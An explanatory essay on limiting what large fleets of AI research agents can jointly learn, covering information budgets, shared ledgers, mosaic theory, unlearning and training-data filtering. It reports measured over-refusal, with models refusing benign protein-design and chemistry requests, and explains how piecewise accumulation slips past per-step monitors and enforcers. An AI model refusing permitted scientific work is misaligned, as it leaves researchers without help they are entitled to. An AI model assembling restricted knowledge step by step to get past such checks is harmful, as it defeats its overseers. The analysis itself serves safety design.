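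Suppose each of 30,000 agents could learn at most 0.001 bits about X. If their findings concern independent parts of X, the amounts add up:

$$I(X; Y_1, \ldots, Y_{30{,}000}) = 30{,}000 \times 0.001 = 30 \text{ bits}$$

Thirty bits are enough to pick out one of about a billion equally likely candidates. But the total depends on how the agents' findings relate to one another. If all the agents made the same observation, the total would be only 0.001 bits. Agents that each held one share of a secret split by exclusive-or could together recover all of it.

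Weak evidence also accumulates when X is a yes-or-no answer, though the total can't exceed 1 bit. An observation that provides 0.001 bits points to the right answer about 51.9% of the time. If the agents' errors are independent, a majority vote among 3,900 of them is right 99% of the time. With all 30,000 voting, the chance that the majority is wrong is less than one in a billion.

Operators could divide one budget among the agents. To keep 30,000 agents within a total of 1 bit, each would get about 0.00003 bits. This works for independent evidence but fails for exclusive-or shares. The number of agents also grows over time. If 30,000 agents ran at once and each lasted a day, there would be about 11 million agents a year, and each new one would start with an unused budget unless it inherited its predecessor's record.

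Anthropic's monitoring shows the scale at which a group check would have to work. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every agent action before it takes effect. In August, it analyzed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system examines actions afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and sends about 50 to people. Anthropic says its monitoring is also meant to catch behavior that develops gradually across several agents, but Mint gives no figures on how well this works.

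### When someone else publishes A

Published findings are available to every agent, so they belong in every agent's knowledge set, and the baseline changes with each new publication. Suppose an agent has run B, E and F with the enforcer's approval, and then a laboratory elsewhere publishes A. The agent can now derive X without taking another step, so the enforcer has no proposal to refuse. Preventing this would have required checking A before publication, and the checker would have needed to know who already held B.

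If A is published before anyone runs B, the enforcer can still act, but it has to forbid B to every agent. The laboratory that published A gives up nothing, while everyone who wanted to run B for harmless reasons no longer can.

Operators can limit how much each step adds to the public literature (a marginal rule) or how much about X is available after the step (a total rule). Suppose X takes 10 bits to specify, the literature already contains 5, and the operators consider anything above 7 dangerous. Under a marginal limit of 1 bit per project, five successive projects can each add and publish 1 new bit, after which the literature contains X. A total limit of 7 bits allows the first two projects and stops the third.

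The total rule fails in a different way. If outsiders publish enough to bring the literature to 8 bits, the limit has been exceeded before the agent does anything. Taken literally, the rule would then block even E and F. A combination works better. Let $S$ be everything the agent and the public have, let $T(S)$ be the information about X in $S$, and let $B$ be the limit. The enforcer refuses a step when

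$$T(S \cup \{y\}) > B \quad \text{and} \quad T(S \cup \{y\}) > T(S)$$

E and F always pass because they add nothing to $T$. Above the limit, the enforcer refuses any finding that brings X closer. Once the literature contains all 10 bits, no finding can add more, so the rule no longer refuses anything. That is reasonable if people already know X. But $T$, like any Shannon measure, counts a conclusion as public as soon as its premises are, even if nobody has drawn it.

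### Conclusions nobody had drawn

Published papers can together support a conclusion that none of them states. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, gave an example in 1986 in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. Raynaud's syndrome is a condition in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. One group of medical papers linked it to thick blood, sticky platelets and constricted vessels, and another reported that fish oil reduces all three. The two groups hardly ever cited each other. Swanson ran no experiment, but he was the first to connect them in print and suggest fish oil as a treatment. Two years later he used the same method to connect migraine with magnesium deficiency through eleven separate links.

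*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a trial of the treatment in which researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to 12 capsules of fish oil a day or to an olive-oil placebo, without telling patients or doctors who received which. Fish oil helped patients with Raynaud's alone tolerate cold, but not those whose Raynaud's came from another disease. The researchers based their case for the trial on how the oil's fatty acids affect blood vessels, so they may have had the idea independently.

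Swanson's method, called literature-based discovery, is a large-scale example of the moving baseline. Each paper passed its own review, and no author had the whole chain of reasoning, but anyone with access to a library could complete it. A marginal rule based on Shannon information would have counted Swanson's conclusion as adding no information, because every premise was already public.

Famous successes don't show how often such combinations produce results. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. The tester picks a past date and gives a system only the papers published before it. The system generates research questions, which the tester freezes before looking at any later work. A fixed search then finds the eight later papers most similar to each question. A judge decides whether those papers answered the question, partly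 addressed it, asked it again or ignored it, and separately whether the question's premise held up.

Mao tried this on astronomy, with 125 questions per submission. When the system started from the structure of the published evidence, later papers answered 39% of its questions and refuted the premises of 13%. When a language model wrote questions from a direct prompt, later papers answered 15% and refuted no premises. Later papers answered 11% of the questions made by filling in templates at random. One structural generator did better than direct prompting without using a language model, so some of the foresight came from the structure of the published evidence rather than from a model's memory.

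These percentages are uncertain because two human annotators who labelled the same items had an agreement score of 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mao therefore treats the absolute rates as dependent on the rater, although the comparisons between methods held under three different judges. The later papers may also have been in a language model's training data. To avoid this problem, Mao froze another 200 questions on August 17, 2026, for scoring against papers from 2027 to 2030.

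A good question also takes further work to answer. Astronomers had to make the observations that settled Mao's questions, just as doctors had to test Swanson's hypothesis. For operators, the protocol is most useful as a rehearsal. They could substitute an old discovery for X and see how many years before its publication the literature already pointed to it.

### Assembling secrets from open sources

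Governments worried about this kind of assembly long before AI. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether another country could design a nuclear weapon from public information. A small team of physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience worked from the open literature for about two and a half years. When they wanted a test, they described it in writing and the laboratory gave them a calculated result. The government's heavily redacted summary and the physicists' own accounts indicate that Livermore judged their design workable.

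The experiment is good evidence that capable people can assemble a forbidden design from permitted pieces. Nobody built the design, though, and because weapons experts supplied the test results, the experiment doesn't show that the literature alone was enough.

In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a journalist who said he had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. The government invoked the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts data on the design of nuclear weapons even if a private citizen produces it. It also argued that it could restrict public information that becomes dangerous when combined.

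Judge Robert Warren blocked the article in March, after finding that it contained concepts he did not believe were public. In September the government dropped the case because a newspaper had printed a letter with similar information, and the article appeared in November. No higher court ruled on the argument about assembled information. By suing, the government had meanwhile revealed to the public that Morland's account was worth suppressing, much as a database can reveal an answer by refusing to give it.

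Executive Order 13526 of 2009 lets US officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship. The association must meet the ordinary standard for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it. Applied to the six experiments, the rule would cover a file containing A and B but not one containing A and E. It resembles a content-conditioned rule on the whole knowledge set, except that it controls who may read a document and can't stop outsiders who find the same items separately.

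US agencies have used similar reasoning, known as the mosaic theory, to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act. An agency may withhold a harmless-looking record because an adversary could combine it with other information to learn something sensitive. In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), David Pozen accepts the basic idea but objects to how agencies apply it. Almost any fact might be sensitive in combination with some other fact, so a requester can't prove the agency wrong, and the agency can withhold far more than it needs to. Pozen wants judges to examine such claims more closely instead of deferring to officials.

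The same objection applies to an enforcer who refuses B because it might complete X when combined with unspecified other pieces. To make the claim testable, the enforcer would have to name those pieces, at least to an independent reviewer. Naming them to the person who asked for B would reveal the derivation set.

### Whether assembled facts amount to a capability

A person who has every written piece may still be unable to use them. Tacit knowledge is skill that people pick up by practice or by working alongside someone who has it, and that they can't fully write down. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied several laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from published descriptions alone, and all those that succeeded had personal contact with a group that had already built one. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons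 Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that weapons designers depend so heavily on such skills that much of the ability could be lost if the work stopped for long enough.

Judge Warren accepted part of this argument. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because building one takes a large industry and many skilled people. He still blocked the article because it could help a medium-sized country move faster. A lack of skills can therefore reduce the danger of assembled knowledge without eliminating it.

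*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized laboratory trial that tested whether AI can close the gap. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks, some with language models and the internet, the others with the internet only. On the main measure, 5.2% of the group with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either.

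This is the best direct evidence for the objection, but it is limited. The percentages represent four successes in one group and five in the other. With so few, a rough 95% interval for the models' effect runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so the trial can't rule out that the models nearly doubled the success rate. The models are also more than a year old. The participants were novices working by hand, so the result is weak evidence about experts or about agents that control laboratory robots.

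The trial also didn't test accumulation. Its participants had to carry out known procedures, whereas a group of agents might combine separate findings into something new. If the operators define X as a piece of knowledge, the group has it whether or not anyone can use it. Defining X as a working capability instead would allow more research, but the operators would be relying on a shortage of skill. That shortage may not last, because thousands of agents that log every failed attempt and small correction would be writing down much of what laboratories used to pass on in person.

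### What a shared ledger has to record

To apply a group rule, the enforcer needs a single shared ledger of many agents' findings. Besides completed experiments, the ledger has to include calculations, literature searches, whatever the models learned in training, and negative results, which can rule out candidates for X. It must also show who can read each finding, because copying a notebook can bring A and B together without a new experiment. When operators copy or replace an agent, the new agent has to inherit the original's entries.

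If two agents propose A and B at the same moment and the ledger contains neither, separate checks will approve both. The enforcer therefore has to enter A as reserved when it approves the experiment, before the result exists, and only then decide on B. If the experiment fails and reveals nothing about X, the enforcer can release the reservation.

An enforcer that handled a billion proposals a month one at a time would have to decide about 370 a second, which leaves less than 3 milliseconds for each. Most decisions wouldn't need to wait for the one before, because only steps that might contribute to the same derivation set can conflict. But the enforcer needs a list of derivation sets to tell which steps those are.

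People couldn't read such a ledger themselves. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that agents' interactive working hours at the company outnumbered employees' by six to one in August. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and reviewers of a shared ledger would have to do the same. The reviewers would then depend on a program to identify which entries belong together.

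### Ledgers across firms and countries

One company can keep a ledger for its own agents, but its records won't show that a competitor has A. Privacy research shows how safeguards that work separately can fail in combination. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) studies organizations that each publish anonymized records about overlapping groups of people. Suppose one hospital's data show that a patient has asthma, diabetes or an ulcer, and another's show that the same patient has diabetes, gout or anemia. Each release leaves three possibilities, but together they reveal that the patient has diabetes.

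Differential privacy gives better protection when releases are combined. If the hospitals add their noise independently, their combined privacy loss is at most the sum of their separate losses, and neither has to see the other's records. Research findings have no such guarantee, as the exclusive-or shares show, so dividing a budget between companies can't replace checking their combined findings.

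A regulator or another trusted body could run that check if the companies gave it their records. But the companies would have to hand over their most valuable trade secrets, and the body would become an obvious target for theft. Secure multiparty computation, a set of cryptographic methods for calculating a joint result from private inputs, could in principle test whether the companies' combined findings contain a derivation set without showing anyone the entries. The companies would first have to describe the same finding in the same way, which is much harder for experimental results than for names or account numbers.

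Even with perfect cryptography, the check's decisions would leak information. If the check refuses B to one company, that company can infer that someone else probably has a matching piece. Simulatable auditing avoids this by using only information the asker already has, but a joint ledger is useful because it draws on findings the asker can't see. The check could hide those findings by always refusing B to every company, but that would be an outright ban on B.

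When the participants are countries, enforcement is also a problem. Inspectors can account for nuclear material because it has mass and sits in declared facilities, but someone can copy a finding without anything going missing. A government that wants X would also have a reason to join the ledger, learn what it could from the refusals and keep its own entries incomplete. No agreement would cover the public literature, except where the members also controlled publication.

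### The ledger as a map

A ledger that can stop a group from reaching X also shows how close the group is and which pieces are missing. Someone who stole it would get the findings of thousands of agents in one place, sorted by their relevance to X. Removing the list of derivation sets would help less than it seems, because the log of refusals would still reveal the pairs.

The rules on classified compilations create a small version of this risk. They require a compiled document to carry instructions on when its unclassified portions become classified in combination. Readers need these instructions to handle the document properly, but the instructions also point to the association that officials want to hide.

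A similar conflict arose in a recent outside review of Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR saw confidential data, and Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that disclosing the causes of the speedup risked giving others a roadmap. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

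The terms of that review suggest one way to oversee a ledger. Under them, METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose whether any finding depended heavily on redacted material. An auditor with full access to a ledger could check whether each refusal rested on a specific derivation set, then publish how many did and how many didn't. This would partly answer Pozen's objection without publishing the sets. Outsiders would still have to trust the auditor, and the auditor's staff would have to know how to reach X.

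## Legitimate research that cumulative constraints block

Any limit that keeps an agent from X also blocks some research. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because the agent has to leave out at least one piece of every derivation set. The rest is collateral blocking, which is harmless research that the limit prevents. The amount depends on how closely the limit matches the derivation sets.

### Seventeen, eleven, eight or three points

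For the six experiments, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Best score | Can the agent get X? | Harmless knowledge sets within reach (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step check | 17 | Yes | 36 |
| Exact memory of findings | 11 | No | 36 |
| Ban on B and D | 11 | No | 16 |
| Budget of 1, with 1 unit per piece | 8 | No | 20 |
| Ban on every piece | 3 | No | 4 |

The 6-point loss of legitimate research from exact memory is unavoidable. The budget adds 3 points to that loss and the ban on every piece adds 8, but neither makes the agent any less likely to get X.

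The two measures can rank constraints differently. The ban on B and D loses the agent no more points than exact memory does, but it blocks 20 harmless sets, compared with 16 for the budget. This matters if the operators have misjudged what the findings are worth. If B turned out to be worth 20 points instead of 4, the agent could earn 26 points with exact memory and 23 with the budget, but still only 11 under the ban.

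### The cheapest way to break every derivation

The unavoidable 6 points are the combined value of B and D, the least valuable set of findings whose removal breaks both routes to X. The other minimal removals cost 7 or 8. In general, let $r_i$ be the value of finding $i$ and let $D_1, \ldots, D_m$ be the derivation sets. The unavoidable cost is

$$C^* = \min_H \sum_{i \in H} r_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad H \cap D_j \neq \varnothing \;\text{ for every } j$$

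Mathematicians call $H$ a hitting set because it contains at least one member of each $D_j$. The best safe score is the total value minus $C^*$.

The value the agent has to give up depends on how much the derivation sets overlap. If 20 derivation sets all include the same finding, worth 3 points, the agent can break all of them by giving up that finding. If the sets share no findings and the least valuable finding in each is worth 3 points, the agent has to give up 60 points.

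Finding a minimum-weight hitting set is NP-hard in general. But when the derivations are paths through a network, such as chains of facts that link one person to another, the answer is a minimum cut, the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal disconnects the two ends. Standard algorithms find it in polynomial time.

### Deleting one fact from a family tree

The formula assumes that operators can remove exactly the findings they choose. This is realistic for experiments that an agent hasn't run yet, but not for knowledge already stored in a model.

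Wu and colleagues measured the difference with their invented families. They trained four language models to memorize the 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as birth years and jobs. They then tried to remove one family fact from each model so completely that it could no longer be deduced from the facts that remained. They repeated this for 55 target facts, five for each of 11 kinds of relationship.

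They used four unlearning methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so the model becomes worse at producing the fact. Negative preference optimization also makes the fact less likely, but limits how far the model drifts from the original. The task vector method overtrains a copy of the model on the fact and subtracts the resulting change from the original's weights. Who's Harry Potter uses a similar copy to adjust the model's next-word probabilities.

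Let $U$ be the facts that the model lost. Wu and colleagues compared $U$ with the minimal removals $U^*$ that they had found, and scored the closest match:

$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

A recall of 1 means that the model lost every fact in some minimal removal. Making the methods more aggressive raises recall but deletes more unrelated facts. At a recall of at least 0.8, the models lost these shares of the facts outside the closest minimal removal:

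| Model | Gradient ascent | Negative preference optimization | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 34% | 47% | 44% | 87% |
| Phi-1.5 | 38% | 59% | 44% | 79% |
| Llama2-7b | 23% | 31% | 36% | 93% |
| Llama3-8b | 28% | 26% | 37% | 81% |

A single target can require removing more than ten facts. Ten facts are 1.4% of the 700, but even the best result in the table is a loss of 23%, or about 160 unrelated facts. A recall of 0.8 may also be too low, because a method that removes eight of the ten necessary facts can still leave a route to the target.

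The damage was greatest among facts closely related to the target. With gradient ascent, the two Llama models kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. Deleting the target fact alone did little harm, so most of the loss came from trying to prevent it from being inferred from other facts.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, chose the supporting facts more carefully. They used two much larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base, and relationships from the Harry Potter novels that were already stored in the models. For each of 100 target facts, they searched the model for chains of facts that led to it and discarded chains that didn't support it. They then calculated a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal would break every remaining chain, weighting each fact by the model's confidence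 in it.

They scored each deletion from 0 to 1 by how thoroughly it broke the supporting chains. They also checked how many answers changed on facts near the target but outside its supporting chains. The ranges below cover five unlearning methods:

| Facts deleted | Qwen: chains broken | Qwen: nearby answers changed | Gemma: chains broken | Gemma: nearby answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56–0.84 | 5–15% | 0.11–0.57 | 2–11% |
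| Targets and minimum cut | 0.88–0.94 | 11–26% | 0.49–0.70 | 5–16% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.94–0.97 | 26–39% | 0.21–1.00 | 6–100% |

On Qwen, the minimum cut broke nearly as many chains as deleting everything, with much less damage. On Gemma, it left many chains at least partly intact. Perfect scores on Gemma are misleading because a model that has stopped working also counts as having forgotten. Two methods scored 1.00 there after changing every nearby answer and reducing the model's score on a reasoning test to zero.

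A more thorough search can also make the minimum cut larger. When the researchers added names decoded from the models' internal layers, the number of verified chains rose from 2,218 to 2,618 on Qwen and from 828 to 1,376 on Gemma. The cut has to break every chain, so finding more chains can enlarge the minimum cut but never shrink it.

### Leaving knowledge out of training

Developers can avoid this damage by never teaching the model the pieces, but they must then sort millions of documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on text without material related to biological threats. Their strong filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a keyword list. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase.

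The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology. But biologists are the most likely to miss the discarded documents, and a general test is a poor measure of what they lose. A weaker filter gives some idea of how many harmless documents were discarded. In the final phase, it passed the documents caught by the keyword list to a trained classifier, which discarded only 4.96% of all documents and classed nearly half of those the list had caught as harmless.

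Filtering also made the knowledge hard to put back. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on relevant text, over ten times as many as safeguards added after training could withstand. But the models could still use the knowledge when it appeared in their prompt, and a research agent with a search tool can add it to the prompt.

A filtered model also has the same gaps for every user. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes experiments, run with AE Studio, on a model whose developers can remove knowledge by topic. The method, GRAM, adds a separate module of artificial neurons for each sensitive field. When the model trains on text about virology, for example, it can use its general knowledge, but only the virology module learns. Developers can later delete the module or keep it for trusted users.

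The researchers tested modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language. Deleting a module removed the model's ability in that field about as well as never training on it, and didn't make the model worse in general. GRAM matched data filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic calls these results preliminary. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did real tasks, and Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its Claude models.

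If A, B, C and D each had a module that could be switched on or off, nine of the 16 combinations would be safe, and operators could choose a different safe combination for each project. But the modules in the experiments cover whole fields, so removing one piece also removes everything else in its field. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

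### Harmless science that models refuse

Developers of public models can't list every derivation set either, so their safeguards often cover whole topics. Researchers have measured how much harmless work these safeguards stop.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions. The benign version concerns an ordinary human protein, while the borderline and dual-use versions concern proteins from more dangerous sources. They tested 19 models in May 2026, with five attempts per request. These are the refusal rates for eight of them:

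| Model | Benign version | Dual-use version |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign requests as Opus 4.6. It could not refuse more of the dual-use requests, because Opus 4.6 had already refused all of them. Grok's results suggest that a model can refuse most dual-use requests without refusing many benign ones. But the dual-use requests also described legitimate research, so some of those refusals were probably collateral blocking too.

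Refusal rates varied with the type of task even when the protein was harmless. The four Anthropic models refused 10% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of benign requests to design an enzyme. Nearly all their refusals cited the same safety policy, so Weidener and colleagues think they came from a filter rather than case-by-case reasoning. The researchers had run into the problem in their own work, when one provider refused outright routine requests that another answered well in the same week.

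Most models refused less in chemistry. In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) asked 11 models how to make 50 harmless molecules, each identified in four ways. At the highest reasoning setting, Muse Spark 1.1 refused 96% of the requests, Claude Fable 5 refused 39%, GPT-5.5 refused 7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 6%. The other seven models refused 2% or less.

Fable 5 also refused up to 75 of 800 questions about basic properties, such as a molecule's weight or the number of rings it contains. Most of these refusals concerned biologics, a class of drugs that includes proteins. At the highest reasoning setting, Fable 5 scored 60% on biologics when refusals counted as errors, and 95% when Opus 5 answered the refused questions.

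Other testers also ran into Fable 5's safeguards. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's test went to an older model, mostly because of science questions. Another testing company, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

Anthropic says it expected many false positives in biology and knew they would frustrate legitimate users, but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. By September 2026, Anthropic listed biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, though even a comparatively low rate can disrupt a biologist's work.

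Researchers have complained publicly as well. According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz wrote that Fable 5 treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Fortune (2026) describes a backlash among AI researchers against Fable 5's limits on developing advanced language models. Anthropic apologized for making those limits invisible to users and warned that false positives might become more common while it refined its filters.

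These tests don't measure how often a rule with memory raises false alarms. Even for a rule without memory, small error rates add up over a long project. If a checker wrongly refuses 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it interrupts about 63% of harmless 100-step projects at least once.

A checker that looks for dangerous pairs has far more chances to be wrong than one that checks each finding alone. An agent with 100 findings has 4,950 pairs. If the checker mistakes one harmless pair in 10,000 for a dangerous one, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 39%. With 1,000 findings, there are 499,500 pairs and about 50 false alarms. An exact list of derivation sets avoids these errors because the checker doesn't have to estimate which findings combine.

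### A better reasoner needs a stricter rule

Even an exact rule blocks more research as the agent gets better at reasoning. Let $R$ be the inferences that a weaker agent can make and $R'$ those that a stronger one can make, with $R \subseteq R'$. For any knowledge set $K$,

$$\Omega(K, R) \subseteq \Omega(K, R')$$

The stronger agent can derive at least as much from the same findings, so every knowledge set that is safe for it is also safe for the weaker agent. The reverse doesn't hold. The best safe score can therefore only stay the same or fall as the agent improves.

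In the six-experiment example, suppose better reasoning lets the agent reach X from more combinations:

| Findings from which the agent can derive X | Best safe score |
|---|---|
| A with B, or C with D | 11 |
| A with B, C with D, or A with C | 10 |
| Any two of A, B, C and D | 8 |
| Any one of A, B, C and D | 3 |
| None needed | No limit on experiments can prevent X |

A rule that is too crude for a weak reasoner can be exactly right for a strong one. If an agent can derive X from any two pieces, the exact rule allows the same research as the budget of 1. If the agent needs only one piece, the exact rule bans every piece.

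The losses also spread to more basic science. Suppose A follows from two textbook results, G and H, but only a strong reasoner can see this. If the enforcer refuses experiment A, the agent can still work out A from G and H, then combine it with B. The enforcer must therefore also withhold B, G or H. Textbook results are useful in many projects that have nothing to do with X, so withholding them hinders far more legitimate research than withholding A.

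How serious this dilemma is depends on whether an agent can replace the missing piece by reasoning. In the exclusive-or example, no agent can get X from A alone, so refusing B stops even a very intelligent one. Refusing a measurement that theory can't predict also stops it, and even when the measurement is allowed, the agent has to wait for the experiment to run. The dilemma is worst when X follows from established theory, because the agent may already have everything it needs.

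### Making X harder instead of impossible

One reply is that the operators only need to make X too hard to derive, not impossible. Such a rule refuses a step only if the agent could then derive X with less than a set amount of effort, so it can permit more research than an exact rule.

Suppose that deriving X takes one hour of computing from A and B but 1,000 hours from C and D. If the operators want deriving X to take at least 100 hours, they need to block only the first route. The agent can then run A, C, D, E and F for 13 points, 2 more than under the exact rule.

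This works well for an agent with no interest in X, since it has no reason to spend 1,000 hours on a result that doesn't benefit it. But an agent rewarded for X may find the effort worthwhile, and so may anyone who reads its reports.

The protection also weakens with time. If the computing needed for the calculation halved every six months, a calculation that takes 1,000 hours now would take less than 100 in about 20 months. The agent would already have C and D by then, so the enforcer would have no experiment left to refuse. Even today, 1,000 agents can finish the calculation in about an hour if it can be divided among them. The limit has to allow for the computing power and skill that anyone with the findings may have later, which brings it closer to the exact rule.

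The training experiments give the reply some support. O'Brien and colleagues made lost knowledge much harder to restore, with no measurable loss of ability outside biology. With GRAM, the relative effort needed to restore it grew with model size. But both experiments measured the effort needed to retrain a model, not the effort an agent needs to derive X from permitted findings.

If the 1,000-hour calculation has to run on monitored machines, the enforcer can also refuse the calculation, unless someone takes C and D to another computer.
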